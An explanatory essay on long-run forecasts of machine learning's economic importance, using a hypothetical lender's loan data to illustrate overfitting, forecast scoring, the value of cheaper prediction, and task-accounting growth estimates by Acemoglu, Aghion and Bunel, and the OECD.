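# Long-run forecasts of machine learning's importance in the twenty-first century

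## What the forecast claims and how it can be judged

Machine learning is a set of methods by which computers use data to derive rules for predicting or acting, instead of having a person write the rules. Spam filters, card-fraud alerts, film recommendations and chatbots all use it. Since the 1950s people have forecast that learning machines would be among the major developments of their time. Others have answered that this is hype, or that nobody can see that far ahead. The current version, the importance forecast, is that machine learning will be one of the major developments of the twenty-first century.

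The claim is hard to check in that form. An early version appeared in the Brookings Institution's series *A Blueprint for the Future of AI*, which said that existing algorithms would have an unprecedented impact even if all research stopped, and that the coming decade's applications would transform economies and politics "in ways we can scarcely imagine today". That may be true, but we can't tell whether a change has failed to happen if nobody could describe it in advance, so a forecaster has to state what would count as a miss. The US National Academies accordingly made framing the question the first step of a technology forecast, before gathering data.

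### A rule fitted to six loans

A hypothetical small lender has records of six past loans. The lender knows what share of each borrower's monthly income went on debt payments and whether the borrower repaid. The borrowers at 10%, 25% and 30% repaid, and those at 20%, 40% and 50% defaulted. The lender wants a rule that predicts default above some cut-off, and has a computer choose the cut-off.

The computer tries the possible cut-offs and counts the mistakes. Cut-offs of 15% and 45% each get two loans wrong. Any cut-off between 30% and 40% gets only one wrong, the borrower at 20% who defaulted, so the computer picks the midpoint, 35%. This is a very small case of machine learning, because the computer searched for the version of a rule that made the fewest errors on past examples.

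One mistake in six makes the rule look more accurate than it is, though, because the computer chose the cut-off to suit those six loans, and the lender needs to predict whether new borrowers will repay. Suppose that of five new borrowers, those at 12%, 18% and 38% repay, and those at 33% and 45% default. The rule misses the default at 33% and wrongly predicts one at 38%, so its error rate is 40% on the new loans, compared with 17% on the old ones.

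A more elaborate rule, "Predict default between 15% and 22%, or above 35%", gets all six old loans right but three of the five new ones wrong, because it now also predicts default for the borrower at 18%. The rule was fitted to an old loan at 20% whose default was a fluke. Phenomenal World's *The Politics of Machine Learning, pt. I* (2019) describes how designers usually guard against this. They discount the patterns in their data on the assumption that some are luck (regularization), and they decide how heavily to discount by testing the rule on examples they held back from training (tuning).

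An experienced loan officer might also write the rule "refuse above 35%", but somebody would have to edit that number to change it, whereas the computer can update its number by refitting it to new records. This is a small convenience with one number, but it matters much more when nobody could write the rule at all. The Royal Society's *Machine learning* (2017) makes this point about tasks too complex for a programmer to specify step by step. For example, nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a handwritten 7 looks like. A neural network that reads handwriting is fitted in roughly the same way as the lender's rule, but with a great many adjustable numbers instead of one. The computer compares the network's guess with the right answer, adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference, and repeats.

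The lender still doesn't know why people default. Suppose it spreads every loan over more years, so that monthly payments drop below 35% of income. The rule now predicts fewer defaults, but the records can't show whether there would be fewer. If heavy payments cause defaults, the change helps. If people who have lost shifts at work both borrow more and default more, it helps much less. To find out, the lender would have to extend the terms for some borrowers, chosen at random, and compare their default rate with that of the rest. As Phenomenal World points out, prediction is useful only when it leads to a recommendation for action, and getting there usually takes an experiment of this kind.

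### One idea under several names

Statisticians can fairly object that they have long used the word "prediction" for fitting a rule to old cases and applying it to new ones, and that astronomers were doing this in the early 1800s. Phenomenal World partly concedes the point, accepting that the problem is old but maintaining that the recent success with images, speech and text is new. Statistics also includes much work unrelated to building a predicting machine.

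Machine learning extracts something useful from very large collections of records, known as "big data". "Artificial intelligence" is the broader goal of building machines that do what would take intelligence in a person. Researchers once also pursued that goal through symbolic AI, which tried to teach computers abstract reasoning. Machine learning was so much more successful that, in the judgement of the Brookings Institution, "machine learning" and "AI" became effectively synonymous.

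The wording of the forecast has changed over time. Around 2010, someone making it would probably have talked about big data or statistics. By 2017 specialists were saying "machine learning", although a survey by the Royal Society and the pollster Ipsos MORI found that only 9% of people recognised the phrase, while 89% had heard of at least one application. In 2026 pollsters ask about "AI". The vocabulary seems to have followed whatever was newly impressive, which was first the large datasets, then the methods, and then products that hold a conversation. As an example of the progress in methods, the Royal Society notes that accuracy in one image-labelling contest rose from 72% in 2010 to 96% in 2015.

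The core claim is still that rules derived from data will matter a great deal. Chatbots fit this claim, since their training begins with predicting the next word of a text. According to Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki urged AI companies in November 2026 to adopt a shared measure of how far off a model's predictions are, which is a more refined version of the lender's error count.

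By then the technology had advanced far beyond setting loan cut-offs. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reported that all three big American laboratories released new flagship models within ten days that month. Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), the Chinese news agency's review of the month, said that competition had shifted from the size of models to their running cost. Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max, for example, cost about 60% less per task than its predecessor. The agency also reported that 34 factories the Chinese government lists as exemplary had built more than 1,000 industrial AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence). A mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had used the company's Claude model to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, among the most famous open problems in mathematics. A formal check has confirmed the proof, which is about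 17 million lines of code, but human mathematicians have not yet reviewed it.

### Four readings of "major development"

Whether those facts make machine learning a major development depends on how the term is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts about machines with human-level abilities, finds that different definitions of the target lead to different forecasts. "Major development" has the same problem, since people use it in at least four senses.

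The weakest reading is that most firms and most adults, in most lines of work, rely on machine learning. Surveys can settle this fairly soon. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) ask experts what share of American working hours will involve help from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in 2030, and they will use national surveys to determine the answer. A share that keeps rising and spreads across occupations would confirm the reading by about 2030, while one that stalls in a few office jobs, or falls as firms abandon their trials, would count against it. On a loose count the reading is already true, since anyone with an email account or a payment card depends on machine learning without noticing. But wide use alone doesn't make a technology very important.

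A stricter reading is that machine learning is a general-purpose technology: one that most sectors use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Prices and performance tests show whether it keeps improving. The further inventions are harder to measure, but new drugs are a good test case. Murphy and colleagues ask what percentage of sales of recently approved American drugs in 2027, 2030 and 2040 will come from drugs discovered with AI. Their starting figure was zero, because no such drug had been approved. A large share by 2040, along with similar results in materials or energy, would strongly support this reading. If machine learning had by then only sped up existing office work, it would not qualify as a general-purpose technology, even though it would be a very good tool.

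Economists often also want to see an effect on measured growth. Their usual gauge of technical progress is total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Output per hour is easier to measure, but it also rises when firms buy more equipment. Productivity growth would confirm the forecast if it rose above its earlier trend, stayed there for about a decade, and was strongest in the industries that rely most on machine learning. One dated test appears beside Metaculus' *Will cost-adjusted IT technology be worse than it was 8 years* (2018), a question on a website where members post probabilities. The test is whether productivity growth in American private business outside farming will average more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Members gave this a 48% chance.

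At that rate, productivity would end the decade about 20% higher, a substantial gain. Either outcome of the bet would still be weak evidence about machine learning, because the period starts with a pandemic, fast growth could have other causes, and slow growth might only mean that the effect was late. Refuting this reading therefore requires a later deadline. If the growth figures of rich countries still showed no effect by 2050, it would be very hard to defend.

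The last reading compares machine learning with the greatest technologies in history. In his book *On the Edge*, the American statistician and election forecaster Nate Silver proposed the Technological Richter scale for ranking technologies. *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, by thezvi, quotes his description at length. As with earthquakes, each level stands for ten times the force of the one below, and events at each level are about ten times rarer. The upper levels are listed below, with some labels and examples from the version that Murphy and colleagues gave their panel.

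| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Commercially successful and important in its category | A leading brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | Post-it notes, the video recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars, the internet |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press |
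| 10 | Start of a new epoch for the planet | The rise of humans |

On this scale, the importance forecast corresponds to level 8 or above. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave level 8 a weight of 35% for AI by 2040, more than they gave any other level.

The placements are partly a matter of taste. Silver puts the blockchain at level 7, above the microwave oven at 6. thezvi thinks this is absurd, ran a poll that went heavily against the blockchain, and moved it down to a low 6 at best. Murphy and colleagues state that their Richter question "will not be resolved as it is inherently subjective".

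A later vote would be the nearest thing to a test. The same panel already has one planned for a separate question, the pace of AI progress. In December 2030 the members will choose which of three scenarios best matches what happened, and today's forecasts are predictions of that choice. Similar votes on the Richter level in 2040 and near the end of the century would still be opinion, but anyone could count the votes.

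An invention can be major on one of the four readings but not on another. Silver places nuclear weapons at level 9 because they were the first invention with the potential to destroy humanity, but they would fail the test of wide use because very few people use them at work. "Major" here doesn't mean "good". If the Riemann proof survives review, it will be a landmark in mathematics but will have no visible effect on productivity statistics.

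Measures of AI's growth can differ widely depending on whether they track use or revenue. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, the volume of text that customers paid to process rose 44-fold between January and November 2026, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). The average price fell by 83%, so spending rose only 7.6-fold.

Some of the disagreement over hype also comes from different readings of the forecast. thezvi describes the sceptic's future as one in which AI is "only internet big", with models no longer improving much and people spending a long time getting the most out of what they have. Silver places the internet at level 8, so the importance forecast would come true in a future that one side of the debate considers a disappointment.

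### Scoring a forecast

Once the reading is fixed, a forecaster can assign it a probability. Forecasters usually start with the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. Three of the lender's six old loans defaulted, so the base rate there is 50%, though the sample is tiny. For machine learning, the base rate would be the share of technologies that turned out to be epoch-making among those that informed people once described that way. That share depends heavily on which technologies the forecaster includes.

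A forecaster also has to do better than a baseline method, which is a simple rule that takes no insight to apply, such as "the trend continues". The lender's baseline could be "everybody repays". That rule is wrong on two of the five new loans. The fitted rule was also wrong on two, so it has not yet shown any skill.

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events occur, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. The same check works for ranges. Murphy and colleagues ask each expert for a value that the outcome should fall below in a quarter of cases, and over enough questions anyone can count how often it does. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning may be well calibrated, but their forecasts don't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

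The Brier score penalises both faults. For each forecast, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and square it, then average over all the forecasts. Lower is better. For a forecast of 70%:

- the event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- the event does not happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

A calibrated forecaster who always gave 70% would have an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 anyone can get by always answering 50%.

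The importance forecast fits this scheme badly because it concerns a single event. If it comes true, a person who gave it 70% will score 0.09 and a person who gave it 95% will score 0.0025, but neither score will be enough to tell insight from luck. Nobody can wait until 2100 to see whether it comes true, so the evidence has to come from questions about parts of the forecast that can be settled sooner, like the ones on working hours and drug sales, and from how well similar forecasts and methods have done before.

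## Why cheaper prediction could matter across an economy

The economic case for machine learning's importance this century starts from the idea that it makes prediction cheaper, which is how the University of Toronto economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb describe it. By prediction they mean using information you have to produce information you don't have, which includes diagnosing an illness as well as forecasting the weather. Cheaper prediction could matter across an economy because almost every decision involves some prediction. A similar fall in the price of arithmetic changed industries that nobody had thought of as arithmetical.

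### Prediction as an input

*The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2016) compares cheaper prediction to cheaper arithmetic. When semiconductors made arithmetic cheap, accounting and data analysis got cheaper first, because they already consisted of arithmetic. Engineers then began using arithmetic for other jobs, such as photography, which moved from film and chemistry to digital calculation.

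They expect prediction to follow the same course. Stock control and demand forecasting would get cheaper first, and then people would find ways to turn other problems into prediction problems. Driving is their main example. A city street presents too many situations for hand-written rules, so engineers recorded cars' sensor data and human drivers' actions over millions of miles, and trained a computer to predict what a human driver would do next.

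A cheaper input also changes the value of the things people use with it (complements) or instead of it (substitutes). Cheap arithmetic raised demand for digital camera parts and reduced demand for film chemicals. For machine prediction, the main substitute is human skill at predicting. The complements include data, the ability to act on a forecast, and what *Prediction Machines* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) calls judgment, which is working out how good or bad each outcome would be. In the book's example, knowing the chance of rain doesn't help you decide whether to carry an umbrella unless you know how much you like staying dry and how much you hate carrying one.

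A scarce complement, such as reading time, can also offset the gains. The economist Brad DeLong gives an example in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*. If AI lets everybody write three times as fast, everybody also has three times as much to read. Someone who used to write for three hours and read for one would now write for one hour and read for three, and gain nothing. Anyone who spent less than three-quarters of their time writing would be worse off.

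### What a better forecast is worth

The hypothetical small lender can calculate what a forecast is worth in dollars. Suppose half of all applicants would default, a repaid loan earns $1,000, a default costs $2,000, and refusing an applicant earns nothing. Lending to everybody would lose an average of $500 per loan (half of $1,000 minus half of $2,000), so without a forecast the lender refuses everybody.

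Now suppose the lender can get a forecast for each applicant that is equally accurate for good and bad borrowers. Half of the applicants will then be forecast to repay, and the lender has to decide whether to lend to them.

| Accuracy of the forecast | Average result of lending to someone it favours | What the lender does | Value per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −$200 | Refuses anyway | $0 |
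| 80% | +$400 | Lends | $200 |
| 90% | +$700 | Lends | $350 |

The last column is half of the second wherever the lender lends, because only half of the applicants get a favourable forecast. Going from 80% to 90% accuracy is therefore worth $150 per applicant. The 60% forecast is more accurate than a coin toss but worth nothing, because the lender would refuse everybody with or without it. Lending breaks even at an accuracy of two-thirds. The lender's rule with the 35% cut-off would fall short of that, since it was right on three of five new loans.

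The price of the forecast also matters. If a 90% forecast takes an investigator's time and costs $400 per applicant, the lender won't buy it, because it is worth only $350. If software delivers the same forecast for $5, the lender will buy one for every applicant and make loans it never made before. This is a one-firm example of the economists' first step, that people use more of an input when it gets cheaper.

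A very accurate forecast can be worthless too. If the lender can seize a defaulter's car, so that a default costs only $100, lending to everybody now earns $450 per loan. When a 90% accurate forecast predicts a default, the lender still has a 10% chance of earning $1,000 and a 90% chance of losing $100, for an average gain of $10. The lender therefore lends anyway, and the forecast changes nothing. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) makes the same point about its formal model, in which resolving uncertainty doesn't matter where it wouldn't change the decision. The economic value of machine learning therefore depends not only on its accuracy but also on how many decisions better forecasts would change and how much is at stake in each.

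### Whether judgment stays human

The formal model also gives a reason why judgment should gain value. It drops the usual assumption that the decision maker knows the payoffs. Suppose the lender is considering loans to shopkeepers in a town whose factory is equally likely to close or stay open. In either case, the loans are equally likely to earn $1,000 each or lose $2,000 each, and the lender has to study the town to find out which.

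- A lender with neither a forecast nor an understanding of the payoffs refuses, and earns $0.
- A lender who knows what will happen to the factory, but not what the loans would then earn, also refuses and earns $0.
- A lender who understands the payoffs but has no forecast lends only if the loans would pay in both events. That happens a quarter of the time, so the average is $250.
- A lender with both lends whenever the loans pay in the event that is coming. That happens half the time, for an average of $500.

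A perfect forecast is thus worth $250 to a lender who understands the payoffs and nothing to one who doesn't. But better judgment can also make a forecast less valuable. In the full model, judgment takes time, and a forecast saves the lender from studying an event that won't happen. Agrawal and colleagues show that if judgment is already fast enough for the lender to study both events, making it even faster reduces the value of the forecast. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, add that better prediction raises the returns to some kinds of judgment and lowers them for others.

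One reader of the 2016 article raised a more basic difficulty, asking why a machine that can predict what most people would decide on an ethical question couldn't adopt that answer. Another pointed out that in the driving example, the computer predicts the driver's action and so already replaces the driver's judgment as well as the prediction. The three economists rule this out in their model by assuming that only humans can work out payoffs. They defended the assumption by arguing that no AI could yet infer what a person values, except in simple experiments in closed settings.

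The assumption seems less safe for systems that learn from what people say and do, such as chatbots. If it is wrong, machines would take over more of each decision. That would support the forecast that machine learning will be important, but weaken the reassuring claim that human judgment will be in greater demand.

### Improvements that feed each other

The gains described so far come once per decision. If the lender adopts the forecast, its profits rise to a new level and stay there. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) note in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that some innovations have a similar effect on a whole economy. They raise productivity growth while adoption spreads, but the effect fades once everyone who wants the product has it. The effects last longer for two kinds of innovation, general-purpose technologies and methods of invention. A forecast for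 a whole century therefore depends heavily on whether machine learning is either of these.

The standard account of general-purpose technologies comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992; journal version 1995). In their account, improvements in the core technology make it more worthwhile for firms in other industries to invent things that use it. Those inventions increase demand for the core technology, which makes further improvements more worthwhile. Because each round raises the return on the next, growth can continue long after the original invention.

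The same loop can stall when each investment is profitable only if the other is made too. Suppose a software firm could spend $10 million on a better system for reading medical scans, and a hospital group could spend $10 million reorganising its clinics around such a system. If both invest, each gets back $18 million, a profit of $8 million. If only one invests, it gets back $4 million and loses $6 million. Both may therefore wait.

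Even if they agree, they'll probably spend too little from everyone else's point of view. The hospitals' experience would help the firm improve its software, which might then help factories inspect parts. But the hospitals earn nothing from the factories, so they have no reason to count that benefit when they set their budget. When many industries benefit from each other's improvements in this way, weak incentives in one hold back invention in the rest.

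Something similar happens inside a single organisation. In their later book *Power and Prediction*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Gans discuss an AI that could fit lessons to each pupil. They think building the prediction model is the easier part, because schools teach by age and many other parts of the system grew up around that rule. Even a very powerful AI may add little until those parts change too. *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) works out one reason for this. Acting on forecasts makes decisions vary more, which causes trouble for anyone whose own decisions depend on them. For example, a shop that orders a different quantity each week causes problems for a supplier who planned on a fixed order. Firms whose departments work independently can adopt AI more easily, but they give up the benefits of close coordination.

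Machine learning could matter enormously and still show small effects for years if the economy has to reorganise first. But believers can also use this delay to excuse any disappointing figure, so this part of the theory supports the forecast of machine learning's importance only if someone says in advance how long the reorganisation should take.

### A method of invention

A technology can also change how researchers find new things. In 1957, the economist Zvi Griliches called the hybridisation of corn the "invention of a method of inventing", because it gave breeders a way to produce many new varieties for different localities. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, argue that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, belongs in the same category. They compare it to the optical lens. Lenses were useful in spectacles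 but had a much larger effect through microscopes and telescopes, which let scientists see things nobody had seen before.

Most research tools change only one area. Genetically engineered mice transformed biomedical research, but they have no obvious use in energy or aerospace. Industrial robots are useful in production but don't change research much. Cockburn and colleagues think deep learning could be both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention, a combination they consider very rare. Their opening example is Atomwise, a company that uses neural networks to predict which molecules will be biologically active, so that chemists can choose better candidates to test. No drug found this way had reached the market when they wrote.

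The distinction matters more the longer the forecast runs. In an economy that grows by 1% a year, a one-off improvement that raises output by 10% has the larger effect at first, but a better way of doing research that lifts growth to 1.2% a year overtakes it after about 48 years. The lead then keeps widening for as long as the faster growth lasts. Growth models are needed to estimate how large such an effect could be.

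Cockburn and colleagues reasoned that a general-purpose research tool should spread from computer science into other subjects. To look for evidence of this, they used keywords to sort 95,840 AI publications from 1990 to 2015 into three fields: learning systems, robotics, and symbolic systems (the older approach based on hand-written logic). They estimated that by the end of 2015, nearly two-thirds of AI publications were appearing outside computer science. The number of learning papers in those other subjects more than doubled in the seven years from 2009, reaching just under half of all AI publications.

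The results by subject are less consistent. The table below gives the change in the number of publications between 2004–2006 and 2013–2015 for some of the subjects they counted.

| Subject | Learning systems | Robotics | Symbolic systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +123% | +20% | −13% |
| Radiology | +98% | −47% | −32% |
| Biology | +133% | +97% | +13% |
| Neuroscience | +258% | +348% | +109% |
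| Materials science | +105% | +525% | +216% |
| Mathematics | −1% | +78% | +11% |

Medicine and radiology fit the argument well. In neuroscience and materials science, the number of robotics papers grew faster than the number of learning papers, although from a very small base. In materials science, robotics papers rose from 36 to 225, while learning papers rose from 209 to 429.

The patents support the argument less. Of 13,615 American AI patents granted from 1990 to 2014, about 40% were for robotics and only 28% for learning systems, slightly fewer than for symbolic systems. More than three-quarters of the AI patents were in computing, which does not suggest that invention was spreading across the economy. Learning patents increased in the last few years of the data, and some of the shift toward learning may not have shown up yet because patents take years to be granted.

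A count of papers shows that researchers in many subjects were trying deep learning. A larger gap in this evidence is that it doesn't show they discovered more for the same effort, which a method of invention should let them do. Cockburn and colleagues called their analysis preliminary and said it mainly supported the general-purpose half of their hypothesis. They thought it was probably far too early to look for knowledge flowing back and forth between deep learning and the subjects that use it.

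### Kuhn's objection

Ben Kuhn argues against this view in *How useful is data science?* He took up data science because it seemed useful for almost everything, but concluded that you can predict the future only in "limited domains where you already have a lot of data" about earlier cases. He thinks data science is suited to improving existing systems, such as those for targeting advertisements, pricing plane tickets or dispatching drivers. He doubts that it will lead to many breakthroughs, and expects it to be worthwhile mostly for organisations large enough to care about small improvements.

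Whether better prediction is worth the cost to a lender depends on the lender's size. Suppose raising accuracy from 80% to 90% costs $300,000. At $150 per applicant, a lender with 100 applicants a year gains $15,000 a year and needs 20 years to recover the cost. A bank with a million applicants gains $150 million in the first year. The small lender probably couldn't run the project anyway, because it makes too few loans to learn from.

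The data doesn't have to be the user's own, because developers can train one model on a very broad collection of data and reuse it where few local records exist. A network trained on millions of ordinary photographs has learned to pick out edges, textures and shapes, so a clinic may need only hundreds of its own labelled examples to sort photographs of skin conditions. A shop with no record of past complaints can use a language model to sort new ones by subject, because the model's training text includes many complaints made to other businesses. Reuse also solves part of the cost problem. If a supplier builds the $300,000 model and charges $5 per applicant, the lender with 100 applicants pays $500 a year for something worth $15,000.

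Atomwise partly answers the doubt about breakthroughs. There are no past cases of a molecule that nobody has made, but a network can learn from other molecules with the same chemical building blocks. Whether this works depends on how closely the new molecule resembles the old ones, and only tests of accuracy can settle it.

Kuhn attributes the small gains he saw to a shortage of data, whereas *Power and Prediction* would attribute them to organisations putting a new forecast into a system built to work without one. If data is the limit, gains will stay small for the rest of the century wherever past cases are scarce, but if organisation is the limit, they should grow as firms rebuild those systems.

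Kuhn is still right that some events, such as a new kind of financial crisis, have few precedents anywhere, and broad training can't supply cases that don't exist. The world may also change after training in a way that makes old patterns misleading, which is known as distribution shift. Agrawal and colleagues allow for such problems in their model, where the machine recognises only some of the situations that can arise. In the others, the decision maker falls back on the safe action, just as the lender did when it refused everybody. If the world grows more complicated and the machine doesn't keep up, both prediction and judgment lose value.

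Small users also need their own data to test whether a model built elsewhere works for them. On a lender's 20 past loans, a forecast that is 80% accurate gets 16 right on average, and one that is 90% accurate gets 18. Chance often shifts either count by one or two, so the lender can't tell which forecast it has bought, even though the difference is worth $150 per applicant.

Large organisations may keep their advantage because, as Cockburn and colleagues point out, the basic algorithms are public but much of the data is private. A company that gathers the most data in its field early on could stay ahead for a long time, and its rivals may race to build collections that none of them will share. That would slow research in the field and the feedback between industries that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe. However, Cockburn and colleagues still saw many new firms entering most of the main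 application areas when they wrote.

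## Growth models: how large the effect could be

Haskel and Corrado, two productivity economists, report that projections of AI's effect over the next decade range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra annual growth in output per hour. For someone who now produces $100 an hour, AI alone would raise that to about $101 after ten years at the low end and about $141 at the high end. Most of these projections use the same short multiplication, which Haskel and Corrado call "task accounting", so it is easy to find the input that causes a disagreement.

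Some models allow much faster growth than that because they assume machines can do both research and ordinary work. Debate about these models is mostly over what would slow the machines down.

### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

The lowest figure comes from Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. If one activity gets a little cheaper to carry out, productivity in the whole economy rises by the saving multiplied by that activity's share of the economy. With several activities, you add up the results:

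growth in total factor productivity = (share₁ × saving₁) + (share₂ × saving₂) + …

Suppose that assessing borrowers takes up 2% of a country's labour and capital, and that software cuts the cost by 30%. This frees 0.6% of the country's resources for other uses, so it can produce about 0.6% more. The software's sophistication matters only through the size of this saving. The theorem is exact only for very small changes, and only if the economy already puts its resources where they are most valuable. For larger changes it is an approximation, because the share of resources that each activity uses also changes.

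Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, lay out Acemoglu's sum as a product of four numbers:

- **19.9%** is the share of GDP that comes from tasks exposed to AI, meaning that AI could make them much quicker.
- **23%** is the share of those tasks where using AI would pay. It comes from a study of computer vision in American firms.
- **27%** is the saving in labour costs. It is the average of a 14% gain in a study of customer service staff and a 40% gain in one of analysts.
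- **57%** is labour's share of the value these tasks produce. Acemoglu needs it because he counts only savings on labour.

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070

The gain is therefore about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The published version of the paper has a slightly lower upper limit of 0.66%, according to a speech on the website of the Bank for International Settlements.

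The estimate is low mainly because of the first two numbers, which together imply that AI will affect tasks making up only 4.6% of the economy within ten years. Even if AI removed the whole labour cost of those tasks, the gain would be just 2.6%.

### The same sum with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel keep the formula and the labour share but raise the other three inputs. They raise exposure to 60%, using a study that looked at human abilities instead of tasks. They raise the share of tasks where AI pays to 50%, because the 23% figure is based on the assumption that AI won't get cheaper for a decade, whereas computing costs have been falling by about 22% a year. They raise the saving to 40% by including a 56% gain for programmers, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was too narrow, and by using the larger gain that customer service staff reached after a few months.

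0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

That is 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's result. Changing one input at a time raises Acemoglu's 0.7% to 2.1% with the higher exposure, 1.5% with the higher share of tasks where AI is profitable, and 1.0% with the larger saving. Exposure matters most, but no single input explains the whole gap.

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues at the OECD do a similar calculation sector by sector in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025), using a saving of 30%. They expect between 30% and 60% of American firms to use AI in their core business by 2034, depending on whether it spreads as slowly as electricity did or as fast as mobile phones. They also apply the saving to capital as well as labour, since a worker who finishes sooner also frees the desk and the computer. This removes the 57%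 from the calculation, which raises the result by three-quarters.

A related article, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), estimates the US gain in total factor productivity at around 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year. If the low end of that range corresponds to the slowest adoption and the high end to the fastest, economy-wide exposure must be between a third and two-fifths. The table's exposure figures for the OECD are inferred from the productivity estimates in this way.

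| Estimate | Tasks exposed | Share put to use | Saving | Labour share | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% |
| OECD, slow adoption | about 33% | 30% | 30% | not applied | 3% |
| OECD, fast adoption | about 39% | 60% | 30% | not applied | 7% |

The OECD's fast case gives a result close to Aghion and Bunel's estimate, although it assumes much lower exposure, because it also assumes that more firms use AI and that the saving is worth more.

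The 23% is probably the weakest number in the low estimate. Firms must pay to adapt the software and check its work as well as for computing, so their total costs will probably fall more slowly than 22% a year, but it is hard to believe they won't fall at all for ten years. In the high estimate, the 60% exposure is the most doubtful number, because the 40% saving comes from customer service, analysis and programming, which suit a language model unusually well, and nobody has shown that it would carry over to most of the other exposed work.

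Acemoglu's estimate of the labour saved on each task may also be out of date. *AI Economics* (2026) compares his inputs with those in a January 2026 estimate by Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Both estimates cover a little under a fifth of the wage bill. But the experiments behind Acemoglu's figure, from 2022 and 2023, found that people worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, while Anthropic's records of conversations from late 2025 suggest 9 to 12 times. Doing a task in a tenth of the time saves 90% of the labour, so the saving across a fifth of the wage bill is 18%. Spread over ten years, that is 1.8 percentage points a year, which matches Anthropic's headline figure. Allowing for tasks where Claude fails, and for new bottlenecks around the tasks it speeds up, lowers the figure to between 0.7 and 1.2.

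These speed-ups may be overstated, because people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, and a record of the conversation doesn't show how long they spent checking the answer. A randomised experiment avoids the first problem and can measure the second. Still, even the adjusted range is at least ten times Acemoglu's estimate, although both involve almost the same share of the economy.

The size of the effect also depends on the country. Filippucci and colleagues find that AI could speed up 50% to 80% of tasks in finance, publishing, professional services and information technology, but only about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. The five most exposed sectors make up a quarter of the American economy, but only about 15% of Japan's or Italy's. The team projects that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour in the United States, and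 0.2 to 0.8 in Japan and Italy.

Trade spreads some of the gain from AI to countries that use little of it. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) models this for the OECD and G20 economies. A country that is slow to adopt AI can still import cheaper goods and services from countries that adopt it faster. But if its exports compete with theirs, it loses sales or has to accept lower prices. In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in real income per head, depending on the country.

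Aghion and Bunel put France's underlying productivity growth at 0.5% a year. By Acemoglu's estimate, AI would raise it to 0.57%, a change too small to notice. By Aghion and Bunel's own estimate, AI would more than double it, and if that lasted a decade, it would meet the productivity test for the importance forecast. But they expect the extra growth to stop once the whole economy has adopted AI.

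Task accounting also has a ceiling. If AI could do every task, every use was profitable, and the labour cost fell to nothing, the formula would give 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.57, or a large but one-time gain of 57%. The theorem was not meant for changes this large, and actual output could rise by far more if machines did all the work. Forecasting growth that keeps accelerating therefore requires a different kind of model.

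### Machines that do research

Growth models treat new ideas as a product, with a production function like that of a factory. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a version that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

new ideas per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and A is the current level of technology. The exponent λ describes how much additional researchers contribute, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, L^λ / A^β. If β is above zero, every advance makes the next percentage point of growth harder to achieve, and growth fades unless the number of researchers keeps rising. Industries from farming to semiconductors have followed this pattern, needing more and more research to sustain the same rate of progress.

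Faster computer chips might increase the number of machine researchers, though not the number of human ones. Suppose a technology takes ten years to double in performance, doubling the research effort halves the time a doubling takes, and each doubling in performance also doubles the amount of research machines do. The speed of later doublings then depends on how much harder each one is than the one before.

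| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Years for successive doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 10, 7.5, 5.6, 4.2 … | Accelerates |
| 2 times | 10, 10, 10, 10 … | Stays constant |
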